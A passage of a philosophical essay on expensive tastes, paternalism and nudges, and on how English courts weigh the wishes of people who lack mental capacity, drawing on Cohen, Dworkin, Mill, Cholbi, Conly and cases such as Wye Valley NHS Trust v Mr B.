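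Cohen and Dworkin disagree about a man who loves photography but can't afford it. His neighbor, on the same income, can easily afford to go fishing, but the photographer hates fishing and can't help it. Cohen would subsidize his photography, and Dworkin would not. Cohen also mentions people who feel the cold more than others and need heavy sweaters and a lot of fuel to be comfortable. They have an expensive taste in the same sense, and it seems harsh to tell them that the heating bill is their own responsibility.

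On this view, what others owe Vera depends on her history. If she took up fine cooking knowing what it would cost, Cohen would give her nothing extra. If she grew up on such food and can't learn to enjoy anything else, she has a claim to more than Sam. If she could still learn, she can ask others to subsidize her learning, but she can't expect them to pay for her dinners unless the dinners would cost less. Suppose a course costing 200 units would leave her as content as Sam on 20 units a week. It would save 60 units a week and pay for itself within four weeks, so she could ask others to pay for the course but not for the truffles.

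Dworkin can answer that Vera identifies with her tastes. He counts tastes and ambitions as part of the person, and physical and mental powers as part of the person's circumstances. If Vera is glad to be someone who loves food, she can't treat this love as a handicap for which others should compensate her. Dworkin makes an exception for cravings that people wish they didn't have, because such cravings interfere with what people want to do with their lives.

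Cohen replies that people can identify with a taste and still regret its price. Someone may be glad to love Alban Berg's difficult music, but the music isn't good because it is more expensive to hear than bebop. She can therefore take responsibility for her taste but not for its price. Cohen also thinks the exception for cravings is unfair to people too unreflective to wish they didn't have them.

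Cohen accepts that some burdens are part of a commitment. Scanlon describes a believer whose religion makes him feel guilty, and finds it odd to compensate him as if his guilt were bad luck. The believer thinks he ought to feel guilty and wouldn't choose to be rid of the feeling. Cohen therefore limits compensation to disadvantages that people didn't choose and would choose to be without. Under this rule, someone who wants to build a monument to his god can ask for help if stone happens to be expensive, but not if his god requires the monument because it is a burden to pay for.

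Knight (2009), in *Egalitarian Justice and Valuational Judgment*, examines Cohen's later clarification that people can be denied compensation only if they are responsible for the expense of their taste, not just for having it. In Knight's example, Steve developed a taste for steak when a steak and a hamburger both cost £2. Steak now costs £10, which he couldn't have foreseen. With £10 he can get 10 units of welfare, while Harry, who loves hamburgers, can get 50. Steve chose his taste but not its price, so Cohen would compensate him.

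Cohen also came to distinguish brute tastes, such as his own liking for Diet Coke, from tastes that rest on a judgment that something is valuable. He argued that we can't reasonably expect people to avoid or give up judgment-based tastes, even if they could, so they may have a claim to help with the cost. Dworkin had opposed compensating people for expensive tastes because they identify with those tastes, but Cohen treated that identification as a reason to compensate them.

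Knight objects that nearly every chosen taste depends on some judgment of value. Even someone who tries a drink out of curiosity thinks it is worth finding out what it tastes like. If all such tastes qualify, Cohen's view comes close to equality of welfare, and Louis will probably get his claret. Knight finds it more promising to ask whether these judgments reduce people's responsibility for their tastes, but leaves open whether they do.

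### Elaborate tastes without the expense

Louis's desire for plovers' eggs is simple but expensive to satisfy. Someone who composes chess problems by a dozen rules of her own has much more elaborate aims, yet needs only a board and a pencil. Elaborate desires do tend to take more money or effort to satisfy, because each added condition rules out some easier or cheaper options, and because others must work harder to learn what the person wants.

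But the cost of a taste also depends on what other people want. In a passage that Mises Wire quotes, Dworkin measures the resources devoted to one person's life by how important they are to others. If everyone developed a passion for truffles, Vera's dinners would cost more, even though her desire had not become more elaborate. Popularity can also make things cheaper. Cohen imagines that fishing is cheap because it is popular enough for manufacturers to produce the equipment on a large scale. If photography became equally popular, the photographer might be able to afford it without wanting anything simpler.

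We can test whether complexity matters apart from cost by holding the cost fixed. Suppose a neighbor gives Vera all the rare herbs and mushrooms she can use, so that she now needs only 20 units a week, like Sam. Anyone who still gave her less because her recipes are longer would be discounting her preferences for their complexity. The arguments about fair shares and responsibility don't support this, because she no longer asks for more than Sam does. Scanlon's standard doesn't either, because it depends on the kind of interest at stake, and a plain monument is no more urgent than an ornate one.

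The amount Vera needs weakens her claim only if providing it leaves someone else worse off. If the neighbor moves away and she needs 80 units again, an equal split will leave her 30 short. But if Sam has no use for 30 of his 50, he loses nothing by giving them to her. Her wish for a better dinner is then a good reason for him to give them to her, even if she can't demand them.

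## Respect for people who choose badly

Vera can't demand that Sam pay for her truffles, but she may spend her own money on them. Ruth likewise has authority over her voyage, which seems to protect her even from friends who want to stop her for her own good. Whether she keeps that protection when she chooses badly depends on why people have such authority.

### Kinds of paternalism

Some paternalists would correct only people's means, while others would also correct their ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* (2002) calls the first kind weak and the second kind strong. A weak paternalist would make people wear seat belts if they really prefer safety to convenience. A strong paternalist would make a motorcyclist wear a helmet even if he cares more about the wind in his hair than about his safety, because she thinks he has the wrong priorities. Both would restrain a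 man who jumps out of a window expecting to float to the ground, but only the strong paternalist would restrain a man who jumps because he thinks it is important to be spontaneous.

Soft and hard paternalists disagree about people who know what they are doing. In *On Liberty*, John Stuart Mill imagines someone about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, Mill thinks we may seize him without really infringing his liberty, since "he does not desire to fall into the river". Soft paternalists would hold him only until they found out whether he knew the bridge was unsafe and was acting voluntarily. If so, they would let him cross, even if he meant to kill himself, while hard paternalists would sometimes still stop him.

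When the bridge is merely risky, Mill thinks we should only warn the person, because nobody else can judge whether he has a good enough reason to take the risk. Mill makes exceptions for children and for people who are delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think properly.

The two distinctions are independent. Suppose Ruth is about to sail with a chart that she doesn't know is out of date. Keeping her in the harbor until someone tells her is weak and soft. Impounding her boat because she refuses to carry a life raft, when she understands the danger and wants to survive, is weak but hard. Impounding it because nobody should want to spend a year alone at sea is strong and hard. If she had never cared about sailing and announced the voyage during a high fever, her friends could keep her ashore until the fever passed. That would be strong but soft, because they would be overriding an end she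 was in no state to choose.

### Mill's two arguments

In *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin (not Ronald Dworkin, who wrote about expensive tastes) finds two arguments in Mill for leaving people alone. One is utilitarian. On this argument, compulsion usually does more harm than good, because people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than others do and care more about how their lives go. Outsiders must rely on general presumptions, which may be false or may not fit the case.

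This is an empirical claim, and critics have disputed it since Mill published it. James Fitzjames Stephen complained that nobody had proved it. H. L. A. Hart thought Mill imagined the average person as too much like a middle-aged man who knows what he wants and pursues it when he can. Mill himself allowed exceptions in his broader discussion of government intervention. One is for people who try to decide irrevocably what will be best for them in the distant future, before they have any experience of it.

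An argument like this supports only a presumption against interfering, but Mill's prohibition is almost absolute. Gerald Dworkin explains the difference with a second argument, that being able to choose is good even when the choice is foolish. Someone who coerces Ruth for her own good denies that she is an independent person, even if he is right about the voyage. Mill's one exception fits this argument. He would not enforce a contract in which someone sold himself into slavery, because slavery would end that person's ability to choose.

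Omar's reversals and the experiments on broken rules make the first argument harder to believe, but they do not affect the second. The problem with the second argument is that it leaves open whether some ways of overruling a person are worse than others, and whether a large enough benefit could ever justify overruling someone.

### Three powers of choice

Cholbi (2016), in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, tries to answer both questions. He holds that paternalism is wrong because the paternalist substitutes her judgment for that of the person she is trying to help. This explains why we may argue with Ruth about the voyage, since she still has to make up her own mind. It also explains why consent matters. If Jack, the smoker who can't manage to quit, asks a friend to hide his cigarettes, the friend isn't overruling him.

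But leaving someone's options open doesn't guarantee respect. Cholbi cites George Tsai's point that we can give people good reasons while rushing them to decide before they can think those reasons over. A bribe can also be paternalistic. If Ruth's son pays her to stay at home because he distrusts her judgment, he gives her a reason that has nothing to do with the merits of the voyage.

Cholbi divides the ability to choose into three powers. Recognition is the power to see something as worth considering. Most people see nothing good in turning on every radio they pass, so they don't count it among their options. Discrimination is the power to weigh the options and decide which to pursue. Satisfaction is the power to find and carry out the means, which often takes self-control.

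He illustrates them with a recovered alcoholic who wants her adult son not to drink. We can call them Carla and Dan. Carla wants this for Dan's sake, and she thinks her judgment about alcohol is better than his. She has three ways to manipulate him.

Carla could try to keep Dan from ever thinking of alcohol as something he might want. She would eat with him only at restaurants that don't serve it, change the channel during advertisements, and meddle in his friendships so that none of his friends drank. This interferes with recognition. She could instead exaggerate the dangers of drinking, so that he considers it and decides against it, which interferes with discrimination. Or, if he has already decided not to drink, she could interfere with satisfaction by concealing that a hard-drinking friend has called to invite him to a bar.

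Cholbi thinks the censorship is the worst of these and the concealed call the least bad. His first reason is that the later powers depend on the earlier ones. Once Dan has decided not to drink, he faces much the same practical problem as anyone else with that goal, so when Carla makes the concealed call, she takes over a part of his life that isn't especially his own. If she lies about the dangers, he uses his self-control to pursue a goal she has given him. If she keeps alcohol out of his mind, she controls which goals he can consider.

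His second reason is that each method shows a different degree of mistrust. When Carla conceals the call, she accepts Dan's decision and doubts only that he will stick to it. Lying shows that she doesn't trust him to weigh accurate facts, and censoring shows that she doesn't trust him to think about alcohol at all. Her act may show less mistrust than she feels, but the mistrust it shows is what counts. Even if she distrusts all three powers, she should interfere with the least central one that will achieve her aim.

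On this account, paternalism is always objectionable, but a large enough benefit can justify it. Suppose that interfering with Dan's satisfaction requires an expected benefit to him of at least 5, interfering with his discrimination at least 10, and interfering with his recognition at least 20. If keeping him sober is worth 8 to him, Carla may conceal the call but may not lie about the dangers (setting aside what is wrong with deception in general). The thresholds don't discount Dan's desires, which are added up at full weight to get the benefit of 8.

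Cholbi's ranking applies only when the end is the same and the methods are otherwise alike. People may object more to being kept from getting to their church than to being kept from buying their favorite pasta, although both interfere with satisfaction. Tying a woman to a chair to keep her from a dessert may be worse overall than lying to her about how it tastes, because it uses force.

Cholbi chose Carla's three methods because they all involve deception or something like it, but they differ in other ways. The censorship would take years and Dan would lose some of his friends, while with the concealed call he loses one evening. This may be part of why the censorship seems worse. If we compare changing the channel once, telling one lie and concealing one call, many people would probably mind the lie most. Cholbi may still be right about how the powers depend on each other, but the example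 supports the claim that this dependence makes a large moral difference less than it seems to.

Cholbi builds on three other philosophers who also think paternalism is wrong because of how the paternalist treats someone's judgment. Seana Shiffrin describes paternalists as trying to "take over or control" another person's agency. Jonathan Quong adds that they judge the person's abilities negatively, though they needn't think their own are better, since someone with no willpower can still see that a friend has none. According to Daniel Groll, a competent person's will is "structurally decisive". On his view, Ruth's decision settles the matter rather than being weighed against the harm of the voyage, so her welfare no longer gives her friends a reason to stop her. Cholbi agrees that we should treat a competent person's will as authoritative, but his distinction between three powers lets him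 say that some ways of overriding it need more justification than others.

### Deferring to people who reason badly

Carla may be right that Dan lacks self-control. If she has watched him break the same resolution six times, she has good evidence for it, and it seems odd that she could wrong him by acting on a true belief. Dan also may not lose much. If his reasoning seldom gets him what he wants, it is unclear why he should mind if hers replaces it.

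Cholbi replies that we owe respect to the power to choose, not just to its good use. People can always misuse this power, so respecting it means respecting something fallible. He borrows Isaiah Berlin's phrase "monstrous impersonation" to describe respect that applies only to people who reason impeccably.

He then draws on what Ian Carter calls opacity respect. We can't help noticing that some people reason better than others, but Carter thinks we should not count this as a reason for treating them one way or another. Similarly, a judge who hears inadmissible evidence leaves it out of her verdict. Carter's rule applies only to people whose abilities exceed a minimum, because we have to look at someone's abilities to know that they are an agent. If someone falls below that minimum, others should try to protect or restore their ability to choose, and may use means that would otherwise be objectionable.

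A minimum makes sense here for the same reason it does for the ability to make agreements. But it may be hard to tell whether Dan meets it. Cholbi notes that if Dan were already an alcoholic, his addiction might have destroyed his rational powers or only weakened them. Courts face a similar problem when they assess mental capacity.

Carla would also find it difficult to ignore Dan's failings while weighing the benefits of interfering. To know whether concealing the call is worth 8 to him or only 1, she has to estimate how likely he is to give in, and his broken resolutions are her best evidence. Cholbi asks people to disregard such evidence only to some degree. One way to make this workable would be to let Carla use what she knows about Dan to predict what he will do, but not to lower the threshold. His six failures would then raise her estimate of the benefit of concealing the call without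 making the decision any less his.

### Coercion in the service of people's own ends

Sarah Conly argues in *Against Autonomy* that we defer too much to people's choices. She begins by observing that people are too fat, owe too much money and save too little. The usual remedies are to tell people things they mostly know already and to urge them to use more willpower.

Conly judges these failures by what people themselves want. In her summary of the book, also called *Against autonomy* (2013), she points out that many people who want long, healthy lives eat food that promotes diabetes and heart failure, and that many smokers wish they had never started. She uses research in psychology and behavioral economics to argue that such mistakes are too common and too persistent for advice to correct. If people repeatedly defeat their own ends, a government may serve those ends better by stopping them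 from acting on their decisions. She thinks governments should seriously consider banning cigarettes, trans fats and very large restaurant portions.

Ben-Moshe, in *Internal and External Paternalism*, quotes her insistence that interference must reflect "individuals' actual values, not the values we might like them to have". This makes her a weak paternalist, but she is also a hard one, because the ban on cigarettes would apply to adults who know the risks.

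Conly's argument fits Jack especially well, since he has already decided to quit. Suppose his desire to quit has strength 10, and a ban would raise his chance of quitting from 0.1 to 0.8. The ban is then worth 7 to him. She doesn't need to give any of his preferences less weight on the grounds that he chooses badly. She can say that people who leave him alone with his cigarettes are the ones who fail to take his preferences seriously.

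### Smokers who don't want to quit

A ban also applies to people unlike Jack. Suppose Dora knows the same facts, has thought about them for as long, and would rather smoke and risk dying at 70 than give up cigarettes. If 80 out of 100 smokers are like Jack and gain 7 each, and 20 are like Dora and lose 10 each, the ban's gains outweigh its losses by 560 to 200. But the ban overrides what Dora wants, rather than correcting her means, for the sake of people who want something else.

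Gerald Dworkin calls paternalism impure when it restricts people besides those it is meant to benefit. He suggests it may need stronger reasons than pure paternalism, because some people lose part of their liberty when it isn't even for their own good. Dora is in the same position as the cigarette manufacturers he has in mind.

Governments can't easily find out how many smokers are like her. Almost everyone wants to be healthy, but this doesn't show that they want it more than whatever puts their health at risk. Dworkin makes a similar point about motorcyclists who refuse to wear helmets. They care about not getting hurt, but some care more about riding without a helmet, while others underestimate how likely they are to crash. Only the second group is making a mistake about means, but both groups behave the same way. If lawmakers treat every risk to health as a mistake, they deny that anyone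 has chosen a risk, and they impose health as an end on everyone.

One solution might be a voluntary register of people to whom shops may not sell cigarettes. It would help Jack and leave Dora alone. Conly could reply that the people who most need to join would keep putting it off. That is a serious objection, but it is a reason to try making the register easy to join before considering a ban on cigarettes.

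Jack may also mind being overruled, but if he minds at strength 3, the ban is still worth 4 to him. Conly can fairly add that people seldom feel that seat-belt laws have taken away control of their lives. But Mill's second argument doesn't depend on how much Jack minds. *Against Paternalism*, an essay replying to Conly, also holds that respecting people means taking their rights and autonomy seriously as well as their welfare. So Conly and her critics could agree about every mistake people make and still disagree about the ban, because she doubts that autonomy is valuable enough to rule it out.

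She has a better answer to the complaint that such laws insult people. The officials who pass a ban have to obey it too, and they can admit that they are as prone to error as anyone else. This weakens the charge that they look down on smokers, although they still judge that smokers can't manage their own affairs. But her answer doesn't address Cholbi's view that paternalism is insulting because it intrudes on people's agency, and even a tactful intrusion needs justifying.

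Yet Cholbi's ranking partly supports Conly's view. A law that helps Jack carry out his own decision interferes only with satisfaction, so it should be relatively easy to justify. But if a ban had kept cigarettes off the market for fifty years, it might not occur to most young people to want one, and the ban would work like Carla's censorship. Few people would regret this. Either the benefit is large enough to justify interfering with recognition, or recognition matters less than Cholbi thinks when the option is a bad one.

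### Nudges

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein hoped to avoid coercion by changing how people encounter their options. They call a change a nudge if it predictably alters what people do without forbidding anything or significantly changing their economic incentives. For example, a cafeteria can put fruit at eye level and cake on a lower shelf. An employer can enroll workers in a pension plan unless they opt out, or invite them to commit part of their future raises to it. Lines painted closer together on a sharp bend make drivers feel they are going faster, so they slow down.

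In *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, Sunstein explains that nudges preserve freedom of choice and can make up for missing information or for biases in how people decide. He thinks nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". This is meant as paternalism about means, in which planners only help people get what they already want.

Critics have said that smoking and overeating are often perfectly rational, and that nudges against them impose ends people reject. *Paternalisms and Nudges* (2018) says it is hard to tell whether such behavior is rational, but agrees that Thaler and Sunstein do not take people's true preferences seriously.

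Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, argues that people often have no settled preference that a nudge could help them satisfy. Suppose a firm has 100 employees. Thirty firmly want to save for retirement, ten firmly don't, and sixty go along with whatever the default is. Ninety will save if the firm enrolls everyone automatically, and thirty will if it doesn't. The sixty may be equally content either way, because the default shapes what they prefer, so the firm can't decide which default to choose by asking them whether they are better off.

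Hausman once denied that Thaler and Sunstein's position depends on an inner rational agent of the kind that Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden describe. He now accepts that it does, but thinks they can do without one. His friend Mary, a borderline diabetic, has two helpings of chocolate mousse at a dinner party and regrets it the next morning. Her real self may have wanted to abstain, or she may be someone who wavers and often gives in, or an epicure who hasn't got over a strict upbringing. Hausman thinks policymakers don't need to know which is true, because they can rely on the same sort of common knowledge he uses to judge welfare, such as the generalization that fruit is healthier than mousse.

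This is a more honest justification for putting the fruit at eye level than an appeal to Mary's hidden preferences. It also means giving up the claim that nudges correct only means, because the standard is what is good for most people, not what Mary wants. Hausman accepts this because nudges are weak, and someone who wants the cake can reach down for it. He thinks such generalizations are a questionable basis for coercion, so his argument can't support Conly's bans.

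A nudge probably doesn't impose an end on the sixty undecided employees, because they have no preference for it to override and the firm has to choose some default. The harder case is an employee who needs every dollar to pay off a loan, never reads the letter about the pension, and stays enrolled for years. He was free to opt out, but the default works largely because people like him don't get around to it. The firm could reduce this problem by asking him to confirm his choice after a few months.

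The term "nudge" covers too many methods for a general verdict to be very useful. The words "Look right" on a London street give tourists a fact they can use. The painted lines, like Carla's lie, create a false impression, so they need more justification, which the danger of the bend probably provides. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sunstein would even count subliminal messages urging people to eat healthy food as nudges. Such messages leave every option open, but people who don't know they have received one can't weigh the reason it gives.

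### Whether the person could come to agree

When someone wants to correct another person's values, Ben-Moshe suggests asking whose standard makes the other person's current judgment a mistake, and whether that person could come to accept the standard by thinking it over. Ben-Moshe calls paternalism internal if the standard is the person's own or if they could come to accept it through such reflection. Paternalism is easiest to justify when both are true.

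Two medical cases illustrate the first question. In one, a doctor gives blood to a Jehovah's Witness who refused it on religious grounds. The doctor does this because most people in their society think such beliefs are mistaken, a standard that doesn't depend on what the patient values.

In the other, Mr. R., a 42-year-old father of three, falls from a horse and breaks his neck. He will need a wheelchair and a ventilator for the rest of his life. A few days later, with full capacity to decide, he asks his doctors to disconnect the ventilator. But two years earlier, when discussing this very possibility, he had told his wife that his family mattered most to him and that he would never prefer death, whatever his physical condition. An intern thinks the doctors should refuse his request because the trauma has cut him off from the values he has long lived by. She would also be overruling him,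 but on the basis of something he said himself.

Ben-Moshe describes two ways values can be a person's own without guiding what they now choose. They may belong to the "true self", the fairly stable values at the center of someone's life, and the evidence for these usually comes from the past. Or they may belong to the "ideal self", the same person with more imagination or fewer contradictions. Mr. R. would have a contradiction to resolve if he wanted the ventilator off at once but also said he most wanted to see his son get married next year.

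The second question is needed because people may not care what a better version of themselves would want. If no amount of reflection would bring the actual Agnes to accept the fully informed Agnes's verdict on the convent, anyone who acted on it would be imposing a stranger's values on her, even though the verdict is in one sense her own. The same is true if she could come to accept it only after a blow to the head or some other change that bypassed her reasoning. Ben-Moshe thinks we should be cautious about paternalism in such cases.

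Under this test, the ban is internal paternalism for Jack, because he already accepts the standard by which his smoking is a mistake. Dora has thought about that standard for years and doesn't accept it, so the ban is external paternalism for her, no matter how much longer it lets her live. If someone could see the error right away, as Paul could, we should simply point it out. Internal paternalism is useful when there isn't time to explain, as on Mill's bridge, or when the person can't yet take in the explanation, as may be true of Mr. R.

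Ben-Moshe argues that internal paternalism could therefore count as soft if we broaden the term to cover interference with people's choices that are "not fully their own". This broader definition goes too far if it includes every choice that isn't perfectly coherent. Omar's choices aren't perfectly coherent, and neither are those of most of Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects, but they were still entitled to make them.

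Mr. R.'s earlier promise to his wife is also weaker evidence than the intern thinks. He made it before he knew what paralysis was like, and Mill warned against holding people to judgments they formed before they had the relevant experience. His present wish is based on only a few days of paralysis. The best argument for waiting is that nobody, including Mr. R., yet knows what he will think once the shock has worn off, and he can't change his mind if he has already died.

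This kind of argument from ignorance justifies only a temporary refusal. Ben-Moshe adds that the doctors should do nothing to impair Mr. R.'s ability to think it through, and should keep explaining to people who can hold them to account why they believe he could come to agree. A confident doctor can always claim that a patient would change his mind if he reflected a little longer. If Mr. R. has talked it over for months and still wants to die, the doctors should accept that this may be what he really wants. They could then no longer cite his own values as a reason to keep him on the ventilator.

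## How courts and ordinary people treat mistaken choices

If Mr. R. had broken his neck in England, the intern's argument would have had little chance of succeeding. In England and Wales, an adult who is able to decide about his own medical treatment can refuse it, even if his doctors think the refusal is unwise or it conflicts with what he once told his wife. Judges assess the decision itself only when the patient can't make it. They must then decide how much weight to give his wishes and explain why.

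### When people lose the last word

The Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that people have capacity, meaning the ability to make a particular decision. Anyone who claims that a person lacks it must prove, on the balance of probabilities, that an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain makes her unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a decision. Those around her must first have taken all practicable steps to help her decide, for example by explaining things in simple language or with pictures.

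An unwise decision does not by itself prove incapacity, so Ruth can sail and Dora can smoke. Omar reverses himself when someone rewords the question, but he can still choose his own treatment, because his reversals don't come from anything wrong with his brain. In practice, it may be hard to judge how someone decides without looking at what she decides. A doctor who can't imagine refusing an operation may be quick to conclude that a patient who refuses it hasn't weighed the information.

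Capacity is specific to a decision. Someone who can't manage the sale of her house may be able to choose her lunch. So a finding of incapacity is unlike a low agent multiplier, which would discount everything she wants.

If someone lacks capacity, whoever decides for her must act in her best interests. They have to consider her past and present wishes and feelings, the beliefs and values that would be likely to influence her if she had capacity, and anything else she would be likely to consider. They must also involve her as far as they reasonably can, consult the people who care for her, and consider whether she is likely to regain capacity. The Act assigns no weights to these factors.

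The law therefore gives a patient's wishes much less authority once she falls below a threshold. If the evidence makes it 49% likely that she lacks capacity, she can refuse an operation for a silly reason or for none. At 51%, her refusal becomes one consideration among several, although her reasons are the same. Such a threshold is easier to defend for authority than for moral status, because somebody has to make the final decision. But how bad it is to fall just below the threshold depends on how much weight her wishes still get.

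### How sensible the wishes are

The best-known answer comes from *In re M; ITW v Z and Others (Statutory Will)*, which Mr Justice Munby decided in 2009. He had to consider a new will for an elderly woman who could no longer make one, and whom a neighbor had financially abused. According to Mental Health Law Online's summary of *ITW v Z*, he held that a person's wishes have no particular weight in advance. They may carry great weight on one topic and very little on another, even for the same person. He named five things, among others, that affect their weight:

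- how severe the person's incapacity is
- how strong and consistent her views are
- how it might affect her to know that others had not followed her wishes
- how far her wishes are "rational, sensible, responsible" and practical to carry out
- how far the court can accommodate them within its overall assessment of her best interests

Some of these factors would matter on any theory that counts preferences. Strong and consistent views are evidence of a high s. If someone would be upset to learn that others had ignored her, her distress is a further harm to include in the sum. A wish that nobody can carry out has a low p.

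It is less clear why a wish should carry less weight because it isn't sensible. Suppose a man with dementia wants to go on living at home, where he is likely to fall. If his wish has a weight of 10 and the expected harm from falling has a weight of 7, the balance favors home by 3. If a judge first halves the weight of his wish because going home isn't sensible, the balance favors a care home by 2. But the wish is unwise only because of the risk of falling, so the judge has counted that risk twice.

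Munby said it was crucial how a wish fits with the person's overall best interests, but this raises the same problem. The person's wishes are supposed to help determine what is best for her, so it is hard to see how their weight can also depend on what is best for her.

A lack of good sense can matter for a better reason. Suppose the man wants to go home because he thinks his late wife is waiting there. Like Ron with medicine B, he won't get what he wants, so the judge can give his wish little weight without dismissing anything he cares about.

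In *VAC v JAD & Ors* (2010), Judge Hodge applied Munby's approach to Mrs D, an 88-year-old widow with dementia. In 1995, she had made a will leaving most of her estate to her three children in equal shares. In 2004, after a stroke, she signed another that left everything to her younger daughter, and a homemade will dated 2006 divided it between that daughter and her son. The elder daughter said her mother had lacked capacity both times. Hodge authorized a new will that went back to equal shares, with £1,000 for each grandchild.

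The court had no power to rule on whether the 2004 will was valid, so Hodge may have replaced a will that Mrs D was entitled to make. He could do this because an earlier ruling, *Re P*, established that a person's best interests are not necessarily what she would have decided for herself. The judge in that case thought many people have an interest in their families remembering them for doing "the right thing". Hodge added that this could justify sparing someone from being remembered for the legal battle she left behind.

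This differs from idealization as Harsanyi or Railton understood it, because a fully informed Mrs D might still have wanted to leave everything to one daughter, and might not have cared what the others thought of her afterwards. She could have written an unfair will without explaining it to anyone while she had capacity, but once she lost it, a judge could ask whether such a will was the right thing to do.

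### An unmusical Mozart

Six years after *ITW v Z*, in *Wye Valley NHS Trust v Mr B*, a hospital trust asked for permission to amputate a man's foot against his will. The judge, Peter Jackson (2015), describes Mr B as a 73-year-old with diabetes and a long-standing mental illness who had heard the voices of angels and the Virgin Mary for many years. An ulcer on his foot had become infected down to the bone. He would probably die within days without the operation and might live for about three years with it, although the doctor who gave the three-year figure called it a very approximate guess.

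Everyone agreed that Mr B lacked capacity. He thought his leg would heal if the staff looked after it properly and let him use it. He had told a visitor that he was refusing because the Lord didn't want him to lose his leg, and he became agitated and ended the conversation when anyone tried to discuss his treatment. He had opposed amputation for about a year. When Jackson visited him in the hospital, Mr B said he knew how serious things were, wasn't afraid of dying, and didn't want the operation even if he would die without it.

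The trust made two arguments for giving Mr B's wishes less weight. The first was that the views of anyone who lacks capacity are in principle entitled to less weight than those of someone who has it. In the formula, this would lower c for everything a person wants in connection with a decision she can't make. The second argument was that Mr B's wishes and religious beliefs should get very little weight because they were closely connected with the illness that had taken away his capacity.

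Jackson accepted the general argument only in a very limited sense. The views of people with capacity are decisive, so a judge doesn't need to weigh them. That gives their views more authority, but it doesn't show that the views of people without capacity weigh less when a judge does have to weigh them. Jackson held that there is no theoretical limit to how much or how little weight the wishes of someone without capacity can have. Incapacity is not an "off-switch" for a person's rights, and people with mental disabilities care about their wishes as much as anyone else does, or possibly more. He concluded that it would be wrong in principle to apply any "automatic discount" to their wishes.

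He also worried that a discount would reduce people's options. Both sides agreed that someone with full capacity could reasonably refuse this operation. If Mr B's refusal counted for less because he couldn't weigh the evidence rationally, he would lose, because of his disability, an option open to everyone else.

The argument about Mr B's illness is harder to answer. Jackson accepted that delusions can sometimes justify giving a person's wishes less weight. But Mr B had been ill for about half a century, and Jackson did not find it helpful to picture him as a healthy man afflicted by an illness. He compared thinking of Mr B without his illnesses and beliefs to speaking of "an unmusical Mozart". Rosati's doubts about idealization apply here too. A Mr B who had never heard angels might have agreed to the amputation, but the actual Mr B would have no reason to treat that man's opinion as his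 own.

Mr B's belief that his leg would heal is different, because it was a plain mistake about the facts, like Paul's about the pie. If it had been his only reason for refusing, the case for operating would have been strong, since he would have been choosing a recovery that wasn't going to happen. But he told Jackson that he would refuse even if it meant dying, which suggests that correcting the mistake would not have changed what he wanted.

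Jackson refused to authorize the operation as long as Mr B opposed it, although the psychiatrist who gave evidence and the Official Solicitor, who represented Mr B, both favored operating by a very fine margin. They relied on the chance that he would adapt and on the importance of preserving life. But the staff would have had to sedate Mr B to overcome his resistance, and keep him sedated afterwards because of his distress. His mental health might have worsened. He would never have lived in his own home again, and would most likely have gone into a nursing home. He didn't want to live in one, and his partner had died in one.

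The decision therefore doesn't show that courts must always follow a mentally ill person's refusal. If Mr B had been 25, with a temporary psychosis and fifty years ahead of him, a judge could have given his wishes the same weight and still authorized the operation. Jackson argues that something has to outweigh the patient's wishes, and that the patient's incapacity is not a reason to override them.

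In *Capacity is not an off switch*, Mental Capacity Law and Policy praised the ruling for recognizing the danger of treating capacity as a cliff edge. The ruling doesn't overturn *ITW v Z*, since both judges refused to give a person's wishes a fixed weight and both accepted that some wishes could count for little. But Jackson's argument about options works best when the person wants something that others might sensibly want too. It gives less protection to people with stranger wishes than Mr B's, and a judge could still give those wishes less weight because they are strange.

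### Will and preferences

International law may go further. Under Article 12 of the United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which the United Kingdom ratified in 2009, people with disabilities have legal capacity on an equal basis with others. States must give them the support they need to use it, and measures affecting it must respect their "rights, will and preferences". In 2014, the committee that monitors the convention interpreted Article 12 as ruling out best-interests decisions for adults. If a serious effort fails to establish what someone wants, the committee said, others should act on the best interpretation of her will and preferences.

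On the committee's interpretation, Mr B should have had help with his decision, and his refusal should have settled the matter. Jackson would not have needed to consider the nursing home or the sedation. The committee's standard would exclude Munby's question about whether wishes are sensible, except where it helps to work out what someone wants, so evidence that a man wants to go home only to see his late wife would still matter.

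But the phrase "will and preferences" does not settle which to follow when the two conflict. Suppose a woman with recurring psychosis asks her doctors, while she is well, to medicate her during her next episode even if she objects. When the episode comes, she objects. Her earlier request may better express her will, but her objection is clearly her present preference. Someone has to decide which to follow, and will probably ask the questions Ben-Moshe asks about a person's stable values.

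In 2015, the Law Commission, which advises on reforming the law in England and Wales, proposed a compromise in which courts would assume that the wishes of someone without capacity determine her best interests unless there was good reason to think otherwise. Jackson thought this would only move the argument to what counts as a good reason, and that ranking one factor above the others would not have helped him with Mr B. In a 2013 ruling on wills, reported in the Law Gazette, the judge had said that wishes carry great weight but that there is no presumption in favor of following them. As of April 2026, the Act still only requires decision-makers to consider a person's wishes.

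Series (2016), in *The place of wishes and feelings in best interests decisions*, emphasizes the significant weight Jackson gave to what Mr B wanted. A patient's wishes can also favour continuing treatment. In August 2025, Theis had to decide in *The Hillingdon Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust v YD & Others* (2025) whether doctors should keep tube-feeding YD, a man in a permanent vegetative state with no prospect of recovery. His two partners and a close friend all thought he would want the feeding to continue, and the judge decided that continuing it was in his best interests (Open Justice Court of Protection, *Commentary on Re YD*, 2025).

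The court took YD's spiritual beliefs seriously even though they were unusual. According to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *There are more things in heaven and earth*, treatment can be in someone's best interests even when his condition appears objectively hopeless. A hedonist would find this hard to explain in YD's case, because he can no longer feel anything. A preference-satisfaction theorist who counts desires that are satisfied without the person noticing can say that YD is still getting something he wanted. It also helped that, according to Deans Court Chambers' *Court of Protection Case Law Update*, his doctors did not claim that continuing treatment would be clinically inappropriate.

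Judges may face a hard choice even when they know what someone would want. In 2026, Theis ruled on the case of QM, a 33-year-old mother of two who had suffered a catastrophic brain injury after a cardiac arrest. *Testing the limits of best interests*, a commentary by the law firm Hempsons, describes the medical evidence and QM's beliefs and values as both unambiguous and clearly opposed. Better evidence of her beliefs could not have settled how much weight to give them.

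### Letting people make a mistake

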